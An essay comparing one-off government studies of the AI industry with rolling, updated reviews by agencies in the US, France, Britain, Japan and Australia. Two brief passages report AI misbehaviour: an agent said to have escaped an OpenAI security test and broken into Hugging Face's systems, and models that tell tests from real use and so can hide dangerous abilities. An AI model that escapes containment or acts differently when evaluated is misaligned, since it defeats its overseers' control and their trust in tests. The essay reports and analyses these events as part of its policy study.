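# Rolling monitoring and point-in-time studies: how governments keep track of fast-moving AI

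## Why facts about AI go out of date and how governments collect them

Governments collect facts about artificial intelligence to decide whether to regulate it, to enforce existing rules and to notice problems early. Competition and consumer agencies, technical institutes inside ministries and a few international panels do this work. AI companies and systems change while officials are still writing up their findings. Some agencies accept this and publish one careful study, while others keep collecting information.

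A careful finding in the *International AI Safety Report* went out of date within months. World leaders asked for the report at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on the drafts. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In the cyberattacks chapter of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI systems were automating more and more of an attacker's work but could not yet carry out an attack alone, and that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported".

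On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". (An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take a series of actions with little or no human direction.) Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as one of the first documented cases of its kind. By 22 July OpenAI had said that the agent was its own and had broken out of a security test, according to Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026).

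Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. The closest thing to an autonomous attack at that point was an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80 to 90 per cent of the effort and people stepped in for the critical decisions. Their account of the attacks reported by then is still accurate. But they described AI capability in the present tense, so an official who opened the document in July would have taken it as a description of capability in July.

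A report's evidence date is the last date its evidence covers, in this case the end of November 2025. Information age is the time between the evidence date and the moment someone relies on a finding. The information in this report was already 65 days old on publication day. By the day of the Hugging Face announcement it was about seven and a half months old, although counting from the publication date would give only five and a half.

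### What agencies want to know, and how fast it changes

Competition officials usually picture the AI industry as a set of layers. At the bottom are the specialised chips that do the calculations. Cloud companies put those chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use it, along with data and skilled staff, to train models, including foundation models, which are large models that other firms can adapt to many purposes. At the top are applications such as chatbots, coding tools and search features. The *AI strategic update* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the CMA (2024), maps a similar chain and marks where the largest technology firms sit on it. The CMA was worried that several of them are active at more than one level, because a firm that controls a scarce input and also owns the route to customers can distort competition at both levels.

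Control of chips and cloud computing probably changes slowest, because factories and data centres take years to build. *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities* notes that developers need computing resources, models and data, and that a limited number of technology firms provide most of the access to computing. If an agency studied this layer well two years ago, its findings are probably still mostly accurate.

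Ownership and funding change abruptly, so a count of deals can stay accurate for weeks and then go out of date in a day. In April 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collected press items from four days of November 2026 that included Meta's purchase of the coding company Conductor, which followed xAI's $60 billion purchase of the rival tool Cursor, and a report that OpenAI had raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Because each deal happens on a specific date, officials can correct the record as soon as they hear of it.

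What the models can do changes faster and more continuously. Researchers often measure it by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a shorter update from October 2025, that this length had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours over the previous year. That increase is at least sixfold and, if steady, would mean the figure doubled about every four and a half months, so a figure seven and a half months old would be too low by a factor of three. The figure also depends on how it is defined. For tasks that agents complete reliably, Bengio and colleagues gave a figure of about half an hour in February 2026, up from under ten minutes a year before. Both figures can be right, but an official who confused the two measures would conclude that AI had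 become less capable between October 2025 and February 2026.

The gap between the best models and those anyone can download also changes. The UK's AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator who learns what a closed model can do to a computer network therefore also learns roughly what downloadable models will be able to do in half a year, and that warning time has been shrinking.

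Harm in use poses a different problem because the evidence arrives late. Officials can see that cyberattacks have become more frequent, but some of the rise could come from better detection, and incident reports rarely show whether AI made the difference. If governments act early, they may lock in a bad rule, but if they wait for conclusive data, the damage may already have happened. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Collecting data more often helps only partly, because someone still has to work out the causes.

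Whittlestone and Clark anticipated much of this list in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to track which actors hold the talent, computing power and data, how widely each sector had adopted AI, how research was advancing, and concrete cases of harm. They argued that officials already used regular inflation figures to run economic policy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they only occasionally convened groups of experts, which was too slow. They conceded that an ad hoc group can be the best method where very little is known or several rapid changes have just occurred, but thought that without continuous data, governments would often not know when to convene one.

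### Studying a market, investigating a firm

A market study is a competition or consumer agency's inquiry into how a whole market works. A case against one firm starts from a suspected breach of the law, which the agency has to prove. The CMA has separate powers to enforce prohibitions on anti-competitive behaviour, review mergers, and investigate how a market operates. *Briefing Paper on AI competition and regulation* (2025), by the economics consultancy Oxera, also treats market inquiries, merger control and antitrust cases as separate tools. Outsiders can learn much more from a market study, because it covers many firms without accusing any of them and usually ends in a public document. Investigators in a case collect evidence relevant to the alleged offence, keep most of it confidential, and may take years.

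Many agencies have taken up generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *A Database of Antitrust Initiatives Targeting Generative AI* (Schrepel, 2024) is a public list that the law professor Thibault Schrepel and two of his students have kept since January 2024. It is meant to cover every effort by an antitrust authority in the area. Schrepel asked readers to send in missing entries and was still revising the list in March 2026. The list is a generous measure of agency activity because one agency can appear several times, and Schrepel notes that some entries are not wholly about generative AI and may only mention it.

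The G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) draws on eight jurisdictions, the seven member countries and the European Union, though it covers digital markets in general. One national fair trade commission published a report and policy statement on generative AI on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission published report and policy statement on generative AI* (2026). Its consultation ran from July to September 2025, so the submissions were about six months old when the report was published.

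At a 2024 roundtable of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the chair described a push for more competition in AI before dominant positions became entrenched. Some lawyers think this haste is unwise. *GenAI and Antitrust* (2025), a law journal article subtitled "Tread Lightly in Times of Uncertainty", argues that rules on safety, data and copyright will also shape these markets. A competition agency that looks only at competition can therefore miss other causes of change in the market.

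Evidence from AI companies can be compulsory, meaning that the law lets an agency demand it, or voluntary. Companies may volunteer evidence by answering a questionnaire, giving an interview or granting early access to a model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers using Section 6(b) orders, which compel companies to provide information without accusing them of an offence. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) points out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote the paper, admire the institute but regard its access as under threat.

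Legal orders let an agency get information from reluctant firms and ask every firm the same question. They are also slower, because lawyers argue over scope, and a company under order tends to answer only what the agency asked. Officials who do not yet know what to ask may learn more from a voluntary conversation.

Governments can also use information that is already public. Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, they would test products on sale with only the access an ordinary customer has. This would avoid legal fights over access and reliance on companies' goodwill. It would have been of little use in July 2026, when the agent that broke into Hugging Face came from a company's internal security test.

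### Looking once and continuing to look

In a point-in-time study, an agency gathers evidence up to a fixed date, publishes the findings and closes the inquiry. The FTC's partnership study is one example. Gender Shades, an older example from outside competition policy, tested commercial face-analysis systems in 2018 and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM changed its system in response, so a single study can have an effect even if nobody has promised to repeat it.

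Rolling monitoring is any arrangement that keeps collecting evidence with no planned end. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to show changes. Governments monitor AI by updating a review, requiring companies to report, or running tests themselves.

An iterative review is published in successive versions, each revising the last. Competition agencies in the UK, Japan and Australia have worked this way, and so has Bengio's team. The team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in January 2025. Two updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second edition in February 2026. Bengio explained the updates by writing that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant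 changes in months and sometimes weeks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* gives the same reason, that capabilities had outrun the annual cycle. The February statement about cyberattacks came from this review, one of the more frequently updated of its kind. Updates make the information more current, but it still ages between versions.

A standing reporting duty is a legal duty on a company to send specified information at set intervals or after specified events. Some US states have begun to impose such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Until recently, almost all such reporting was voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Reports triggered by an event can be very current. Hugging Face, for example, published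 a blog post in the same week that it detected an intrusion, while it was still working out whether the intruder had touched partner or customer data. Only its own staff could determine that.

A testing unit is a technical team inside government that measures what AI models can do. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, and ten other countries have created similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Testers choose their own questions and know exactly when they ran each test, but they depend on access to the models. The tests are also becoming less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

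### Current, accurate, independent

Anyone relying on one of these arrangements has to ask how old the information is when they use it, how often the findings were correct as of their evidence date, and how much the agency depended on the companies it was monitoring, whether for data, access, staff or money. An arrangement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, the February 2026 statement on cyberattacks was accurate but out of date by July.

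Governments have to trade speed against accuracy because checking takes time. Outside specialists, country nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups all reviewed drafts of the 2026 safety report, which must have taken up a good part of the 65 days before publication. Without that review, the report would have been more current but contained more mistakes. The Moltbook episode of January 2026 shows the risk of reporting too early. Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as its users, drew wide public attention before security researchers found exposed databases and discovered that people were directing much of the activity. A monitoring report published in the first few days would have been up to date but would have misled readers.

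The most current facts about AI also tend to be less independent, because companies hold the newest information and decide how much to disclose unless the law compels them. For example, the estimate that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion came from the developer whose models the attacker had used. Nobody outside the company had the logs, so officials had no independent estimate to use instead.

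Independence can in turn reduce accuracy. An agency that refuses all help from developers avoids one kind of bias but loses access to information about unreleased models, internal incidents and the technical details that make a test meaningful. Yet Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments leave a gap in measurement, private companies will fund measurement schemes that suit their own commercial interests. Clark was working at Anthropic, an AI developer, at the time.

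## The case for a single bounded study

An agency that does not want to rely on what AI companies choose to disclose can order them to hand over documents. This is hard work for both sides, because company staff have to search archives and officials have to read whatever arrives. Few agencies could spare the staff to do this permanently, so a practical reason to run a point-in-time study is that staff can answer one question properly and then stop.

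With a fixed question, officials know which documents they need and companies know when they have complied. The agency can use legal compulsion to get contracts and internal memos, which are better evidence of motive than answers prepared for a regulator because executives wrote them for each other. Evidence stops arriving on a set date, so staff have time to compare one company's papers with its partner's, and both with what the companies told the press. Because the record is closed, critics can also argue that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence without wondering whether the evidence has changed since.

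The burden a bounded study places on companies ends when the study does. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a few companies attract questions from many governments at once. In early 2024, the FTC, the CMA, the European Commission and the French competition authority were all looking at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

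The case for a single study is strongest for facts that are hard to obtain and slow to change, such as contract terms. Anthropic's September 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly committed Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, so an official who read the terms a year late would still have learned something useful. The case is weak for model capabilities because they change so fast.

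### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC's partnerships study is the clearest example of the method. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission require a company to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about its business, its management and its relations with other companies. The Commission may publish what it learns where that serves the public interest, but staff must aggregate or anonymise trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Section 6(b) also covers regular reporting, and the Commission's tobacco studies under it have gone on for decades, but the Commission chose to make the AI study a single exercise.

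In January 2024 the Commission voted to send orders to three cloud providers (Google's owner Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) and two developers (OpenAI and Anthropic). Each cloud provider had a partnership with one of the developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Staff picked these partnerships because press reports indicated that they were the largest of their kind. By the time the study came out, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had reportedly invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

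Section 6(b) studies often go to fewer than ten companies, and the usual explanation is that this avoids review under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, a federal agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies must first publish its plans and take comments for 60 days. It then needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agency rules and budgets, and the public gets another 30 days to comment. The law exempts investigations of particular parties but not general studies of an industry.

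FTC staff gave a different reason for keeping this study small, which was to balance speed against a proper understanding of deals that were still changing. Five companies were probably enough anyway, because the question concerned only three partnerships. A small group can also yield a lot of data. An earlier FTC study of five technology companies, published in 2021, found 616 acquisitions that the companies had not had to report. The limit would do more damage in a study of AI applications, where hundreds of firms compete and a sample of nine could easily be misleading.

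The orders contained five requests. Each company had to hand over its partnership agreements, including side letters, and explain every strategic reason for the deal. It had to document its influence over its partner, covering decisions about products, prices and hiring as well as board seats and regular meetings. It had to produce any analysis of the deal's effects prepared for senior management. It also had to provide senior management documents dating back to 1 January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, market conditions and its willingness to sell cloud services to others. Last, it had to supply whatever it had already given other governments on these subjects, which required little extra work and let staff check whether any company had given regulators in Brussels or London a different account.

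The companies provided confidential information until September 2024, and the Commission voted to release the staff report on 17 January 2025. Staff added public information up to January, but the findings based on confidential material were about three and a half months old on publication day, compared with 65 days for the 2026 safety report.

Much about the deals was already public, including the size of the investments and the developers' promises to spend billions on their partners' clouds. The documents added detail on the terms and cast doubt on parts of the public account. At least one company had claimed publicly that the investment and the cloud spending were separate deals, but internal papers suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. One cloud provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that its risk was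 low because it could resell or use the computing equipment if its partner ran out of money.

Staff also learned how much the cloud providers knew about their partners' businesses. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One could view its partner's weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud. Several of these facts bear directly on whether the developers are independent competitors, and officials could not have found them by testing a chatbot or reading a press release.

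However, outsiders cannot check most of this. The footnotes cite nonpublic company documents, and staff blacked out names, figures and sometimes whole sentences. They had little choice, since a single detail can identify a company in a study of three cloud providers. But the phrase "at least one" leaves readers unable to tell whether a practice involved one company or all three. The fixed record is mostly useful inside the FTC, where staff can go back to the originals.

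The narrow question also left gaps. Staff found that some partner discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones. But they could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices, because the study did not cover discounts outside the partnerships.

### The dispute over what the study could support

Staff ended with a section on areas to watch. They suggested that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the partnered developers to change cloud provider, and give the cloud providers sensitive information that their rivals lack.

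Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but dissented from this section, and each joined the other's statement. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) accepted that a quick, narrow study may have been appropriate, because AI was changing so fast that a slower one might have lost relevance. But he argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry "or even about the partnerships themselves". He told readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

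In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the "more granular understanding" of the deals but described the evidence as "snapshots". She also proposed a later study of whether contracts between these companies contain terms that restrict speech in consumer products.

FTC staff had replied in the section itself that an analysis of competitive effects was beyond the report's scope. They wrote that such an analysis would need facts from companies that had not received orders and would have to follow established antitrust principles. The section therefore raises questions without claiming to answer them. Ferguson quoted the same disclaimer as a reason not to publish the section.

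He was right about the inference. Whether a cloud provider could hurt other developers by withholding computing power depends on what else those developers could buy, and nobody had asked them. But his remedy would also have removed evidence, because staff had put new facts in the disputed section. In a 2023 internal document, a cloud provider admitted that it could not serve a growing number of startups needing short bursts of computing power, though staff said they did not know whether this had changed. At least one provider also tracked how often customers chose its own models over other companies' models and used the figures in business decisions. Staff could have met most of the objection by moving these facts into their findings and cutting the guesses around them.

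Still, the guesses have some value. The staff of a closed inquiry won't publish another edition, so listing the open questions is their last chance to pass them on to whoever studies the subject next.

### Repeating the exercise in France

A government can make up for the narrowness of a single study by doing another. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has worked this way on AI since 2023. Its *Le fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d’intelligence artificielle* (2026), a set of press conference slides, lists an opinion on cloud computing from June 2023, an opinion on generative AI from 28 June 2024, a study of AI's energy and environmental impact from December 2025, and an opinion on AI agents from July 2026. Each had its own question and closing date. The 2024 opinion dealt with the upstream part of the industry, particularly the resources developers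 need to train models, while the 2026 opinion dealt with the downstream products that people use.

The Autorité de la concurrence's opinions are advisory. Under the French commercial code, it can open an inquiry into a sector on its own initiative and publish what it finds, without deciding whether anyone has broken competition law. It opened the inquiry for its latest opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), on 8 January 2026 and held a public consultation from 29 January to 6 March, which drew about forty responses. Officials held hearings with Google and OpenAI, with retail, travel and media companies such as Cdiscount, Skyscanner and TF1, and with the data protection regulator and the Bank of France. They also exchanged views with foreign agencies, including the FTC and the CMA.

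Staff then ran an experiment to see which websites AI agents use when someone asks for help with shopping. They used an AI prompt to generate 350 questions from imaginary customers about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport, plus 200 follow-up questions asking for specific offers and prices, and checked them all by hand. Between 20 and 30 May they put all 550 questions to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and recorded the sources.

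The two assistants used very different sources. According to the trade site PPC Land, ChatGPT consulted the forum Reddit for 87.4 per cent of the initial questions but cited it in only 1 per cent of its answers. Gemini's most frequent source for those questions was YouTube (19.4 per cent). For the follow-up questions, it relied on the price comparison site Idealo (87 per cent) and Cdiscount (62.5 per cent). Sellers who want to know why an assistant recommends a rival would therefore learn little from the citations ChatGPT shows its users.

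The Autorité de la concurrence warned that these results have no statistical significance. Staff also used the companies' programming interfaces with web search switched on, so a shopper using the ordinary app may get different answers. But the authority published its questions, data and code, so anyone can rerun the test. The FTC could not offer that because it was studying confidential papers rather than products on sale. A rerun is still only a partial check, because the models behind both assistants keep changing. A different result could mean that the authority made a mistake or that the product had changed.

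OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the English version of the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). A newcomer can enter fairly easily by building on another company's model. Growing is harder, because established firms have more data and can put their own agents inside products that people already use, such as Android or Microsoft's office software. The cost of running an agent also rises with every use. The authority estimated that agents sent online shops in France less than 5 per cent of their traffic but might send nearly 25 per cent by 2030. It recommended that officials apply existing law fully and prefer guidelines to new legislation. It also wanted companies to make switching agents easier and keep technical standards open.

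Much of this is the kind of forward-looking analysis that Ferguson wanted to cut from the FTC's report. The French had a better basis for it because they had heard from about forty parties of different sizes, not only the firms under study. Sketching potential risks was also part of the opinion's stated purpose. The 2030 figure is still a forecast and deserves much less weight than the 84 per cent.

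Repeated studies let officials choose a new question each time. A body committed in 2024 to updating the same indicators might have kept measuring training resources while the industry turned its attention to agents. The subject shifted even within six months. The authority opened its 2026 inquiry into "conversational agents" but published an opinion on "AI agents", having stretched the term to cover both.

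The drawback is that nobody repeats the earlier measurements. The 2026 opinion updates the 2024 chart of who is active at each level of the industry, but it is not a new study of how developers get chips and data. The authority has promised to watch the risks closely, which is a weaker commitment than a date for the next measurement. Translation adds a delay, as the full English text appeared on 28 September 2026, four months after the shopping experiment.

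### A deadline of 120 days

Governments sometimes set a study's deadline before they settle its question. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for it. The 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the report is due by 12 February 2027.

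Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, is one of its four leaders. At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, nobody discussed new laws or rules at the meeting. The Force is separately building a system for developers to report incidents.

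It has less time than any of the comparable studies took.

| Inquiry | Opened | Published or due | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, AI partnerships | 25 January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 358 |
| France, generative AI | 8 February 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 141 |
| France, AI agents | 8 January 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 190 |
| Super Intelligence Force | 15 October 2026 | 12 February 2027 | 120 |

In 120 days, officials can pull together what the government already knows. With the head of national intelligence as chair, that may include material no competition agency could get. Officials can also settle which department is responsible for what, a question that tends to go unresolved without a deadline.

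The Force is unlikely to gather much new evidence by compelling companies to provide it. The FTC was still receiving answers to its five narrow requests about eight months after it sent them. If the Force wanted an agency to put a standard set of questions to ten or more companies, the two comment periods under the Paperwork Reduction Act would take 90 of the 120 days. The Force also cannot establish a trend in model capabilities from its own tests in 120 days. Meanwhile, at the pace that Bengio and colleagues described in October 2025, the length of task that an agent can complete would nearly double between the charter and the deadline.

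The breadth of the question is a bigger problem than the shortage of time. FTC staff finished within a year because they asked about only three partnerships, while the Force's remit covers most of AI policy. Ferguson objected in January 2025 that a quick and narrow study cannot support broad conclusions. The Force's study will be quicker and much broader, so the same objection applies to any predictions the Force makes.

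## The case for reviews that are updated

The case for the iterative reviews of generative AI in Britain, Japan and Australia is that a market can develop lasting problems while officials are still collecting evidence. An early report with some mistakes is therefore more useful than a complete one that comes too late, provided that the agency labels it provisional and corrects it.

The CMA opened its review of foundation models on 4 May 2023 and reported 137 days later. *AI Foundation Models* (2023) proposed a set of principles for the market, but CMA staff wrote that they did not see these as "the finished article". They planned to publish an update after seeking the views of developers, business customers, consumer groups, academics and other regulators. They hoped this "collaborative and iterative approach" would steer the market towards better results, but said the agency would intervene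 if it had to.

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) marked its June 2025 study as provisional in the title, *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書ver.1.0* (*Report Regarding Generative AI ver.1.0*). The commission explained that it had added the version number because the text was not final. The market was so unsettled that it had also chosen a method it described as agile, meaning quicker and more flexible than its usual market studies.

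Publishing early also lets an agency test its concerns. The JFTC listed five concerns about AI in October 2024, asked the public for information, and reported the following June which ones had supporting evidence. FTC staff, by contrast, could only list their concerns about AI partnerships and end their inquiry.

The three agencies collected evidence for their updates in different ways, and none of them has set a date for the next one.

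| | Britain (CMA) | Japan (JFTC) | Australia (ACCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Report, September 2023 | Discussion paper, October 2024 | Part of an inquiry's final report, March 2025 |
| Update | April 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Evidence for the update | Public call for comments, meetings, a workshop | 712 responses, about 50 interviews | Desk research |
| Current promise | Updates "from time to time" | Study continues | Monitoring continues |

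### What changed in the British review

The CMA's first report contained seven principles, which the law firm Bird & Bird lists in *Guiding the development of AI* as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Staff then met more than 30 interested parties, ran a workshop for 45 academics and civil society groups, and spoke to about 20 more parties in early 2024. In the CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024), they merged choice and flexibility, because both were about letting customers pick a model and switch later, and confirmed the resulting six principles. Nearly everyone they consulted thought the principles covered the main issues.

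Staff also redrew their diagram of the industry, adding hardware to the bottom layer and separating the release of a model from its use in products. The first report dealt mainly with large language models. The second gave more space to small models that can run on a laptop, because companies had told the CMA that many uses did not need the biggest ones.

The more important change was in the CMA's opinion of the market. In 2023 staff had described a range of possible outcomes for each topic, from encouraging to worrying. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update paper published on 11 April, expressed concern about the sector's direction and named three risks. Firms that control chips, data or expert staff might withhold them from rivals. Firms with a strong position in search, phones or office software might steer customers towards their own AI. Partnerships between the largest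 technology firms and AI developers might strengthen the power those firms already had. The count of more than 90 partnerships was evidence of the third risk.

Some of the evidence in the update pointed the other way. Developers had released more than 120 foundation models in about six months, bringing the known total to over 330. Google and Anthropic claimed to have matched or beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on some tests, and more companies were making AI chips. A single study could not have shown that the CMA became more worried while the number of models was rising. Readers of both versions can see this change and check the CMA's reason for it, which was that a few large firms were becoming active at more levels of the industry.

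The CMA has not published a later partnership count as part of the review, so the existing one cannot show how quickly such deals have spread.

In April 2024 the CMA also promised a paper on AI chips and another update that autumn. The review's web page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists neither, and its timetable ends on 16 April 2024. The CMA now writes there that it is "embedding" its AI monitoring across the rest of its work and may publish more from time to time.

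Since then the CMA has published on narrower subjects. On 9 March 2026 it released a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), and guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Staff wrote that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, and that a company is responsible for how its agents treat customers. They also wrote that the six principles were still relevant, so this part of the review has outlasted the timetable. Three weeks later the DRCF, a forum of the CMA and the data protection, financial and communications regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on a call for views from autumn 2025.

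Part of the March research was soon out of date. Staff had written that consumer agents still had little authority to act alone, and that fully autonomous personal agents were a distant and highly uncertain prospect. On 24 November Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain. The CMA (2026) said the same day that it expected similar products within months. CMA staff had spent several weeks discussing the launch with Meta, which changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA is still in talks with the company and is reviewing how Muse works in practice. The four regulators have also set up an online form where people can report their experiences with AI agents.

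For the CMA's staff, this arrangement is probably better than a third edition of the review. The officials dealing with Muse needed to know about Meta's terms that month, and a general report on foundation models would have been little help. Outsiders have lost more, because the CMA did not say which terms Meta had changed, and a minister who wants to know whether the three risks from 2024 have grown has no new edition to consult.

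### How Japan corrected its account of chip supply

In the JFTC's first paper, in October 2024, staff wrote that the world supply of GPUs, the chips that developers mostly use to train AI models, fell short of demand and that companies were competing hard to get them. The JFTC received 712 comments between 2 October and 22 November from companies, trade associations, sole traders and consumers in Japan and abroad. Staff also interviewed about 50 parties, including experts, ministries and foreign agencies. In June 2025, staff wrote that the chips had once been difficult to obtain but that increased supply had changed the situation.

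Japan later covered both the 2024 paper and the 2025 report in a note to the OECD, part of the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). For each topic, the note summarizes the 2024 paper and then gives the updates from the 2025 report, so readers can quickly see what changed.

The correction changes what an agency should worry about. In a shortage, the danger is that a supplier or a rich customer will decide who gets chips. Once supply recovers, the bigger worry is that developers cannot easily leave the leading supplier. Nvidia still had about 80 per cent of the world GPU market, according to the June 2025 report. Its programming tools mainly support its own chips, so developers who switch have to rewrite software. Staff also looked separately at training models and at inference (running finished models), and found more competition in inference, where start-ups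 and the large cloud companies offer their own chips.

The JFTC also revised other findings. In 2024 its staff reported that the largest technology firms were absorbing the few people able to build advanced models. In 2025 they added that some of those people leave to found or join start-ups. Staff had also described the whole market as prone to lock-in, but in 2025 they reported that some companies found it easy to change cloud provider. They also included news from after the consultation closed, such as the effect of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on the American stock market in January 2025.

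The five worries in the first paper concerned possible breaches of competition law:

- cutting rivals off from chips or data
- making an AI model favour its owner's products
- tying an AI model to another service
- setting similar prices through shared AI tools
- using partnerships to take over a company's experts

Respondents raised concerns mainly about the first and third of the five issues, so staff explained how the law would apply to those two. The JFTC reported that nobody had yet described the conduct it had in mind for the other three. On tying, it published one developer's complaint that a rival was building AI into a business product that already dominated its market. It also published another developer's reply that its own built-in AI improved an existing service and could not count as a separate product.

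An absence of complaints is weak evidence, though. A small company that depends on a large one for chips or computing power may not want to accuse it, even in confidence. Nobody told the JFTC of a specific case in which a supplier had restricted access to chips. One foreign chipmaker said it never would, because if it sold to only a few customers and they left, the company would be finished. This is plausible, but a chipmaker that was restricting access would tell the JFTC the same thing.

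Some of the figures also remained old. For Nvidia's 80 per cent share, the note to the OECD cites a June 2023 paper from the think tank Bruegel and gives no later source. The JFTC's estimate of the Japanese generative AI market, 118.8 billion yen, is for 2023. Figures within one version can therefore date from different times.

In the November 2025 note, Japan told the OECD that the study would continue but gave no date for a second version. In the meantime, the JFTC has put a form on its website where anyone can send it information about generative AI.

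### Ten reports and a snapshot in Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had a much firmer timetable. On 10 February 2020, the Treasurer directed it to examine digital platform services such as search engines, social media and online marketplaces. According to the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry 2020-25*, it delivered the first interim report that September and another every six months after that. Because the Treasurer had ordered the inquiry, the ACCC could not drop it when other work became more urgent.

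Each ACCC report had its own subject, such as private messaging, app marketplaces, search defaults, online retail, social media or data firms. For most of the five years, the inquiry therefore resembled France's series of separate studies, except that the dates were set first. Staff returned to earlier subjects only towards the end. The ninth report revisited general search, and the tenth, the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025), has a chapter updating the earlier work on messaging, app marketplaces, online retail and advertising technology.

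The ACCC was slow to examine AI despite its reporting timetable. None of its first nine reports was about generative AI. The tenth, the *March 2025 final report* (2025), covered it in a long section, more than two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The ACCC did not publish that report until 23 June, about 12 weeks after the date on it.

In December 2025 the ACCC published *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025), a short update that it called a snapshot. It was the first time the ACCC had examined an emerging technology in digital markets on its own initiative. Staff used published sources and the experience of foreign competition agencies, and did not hold a consultation. The update compares findings from March and December. In March the main products were chatbots, and developers were moving towards smaller models that could run on phones. By December companies had launched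 AI web browsers and video apps, and many were releasing agents. Staff also reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would together invest about A$627 billion in 2025, although not all of it in AI.

Desk research is fast enough that the snapshot covers Google's Gemini 3, which came out about three weeks before staff finished writing. But it gives two release dates for Gemini 2.5, March and June 2025, perhaps because Google released that model in stages. Much of its account of new models repeats the developers' own descriptions, such as OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 has "PhD-level intelligence". The ACCC attributed these claims to the companies and told readers that the snapshot was not exhaustive and described the position in December 2025, which is adequate warning for a document of this kind.

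At the launch, ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said the changes since March showed why regulators needed to keep watching. The agency also repeated its request for a lasting monitoring role under a planned digital competition regime. The government had supported the regime in principle in December 2023 and begun consulting on it a year later.

### Whether the next version will come

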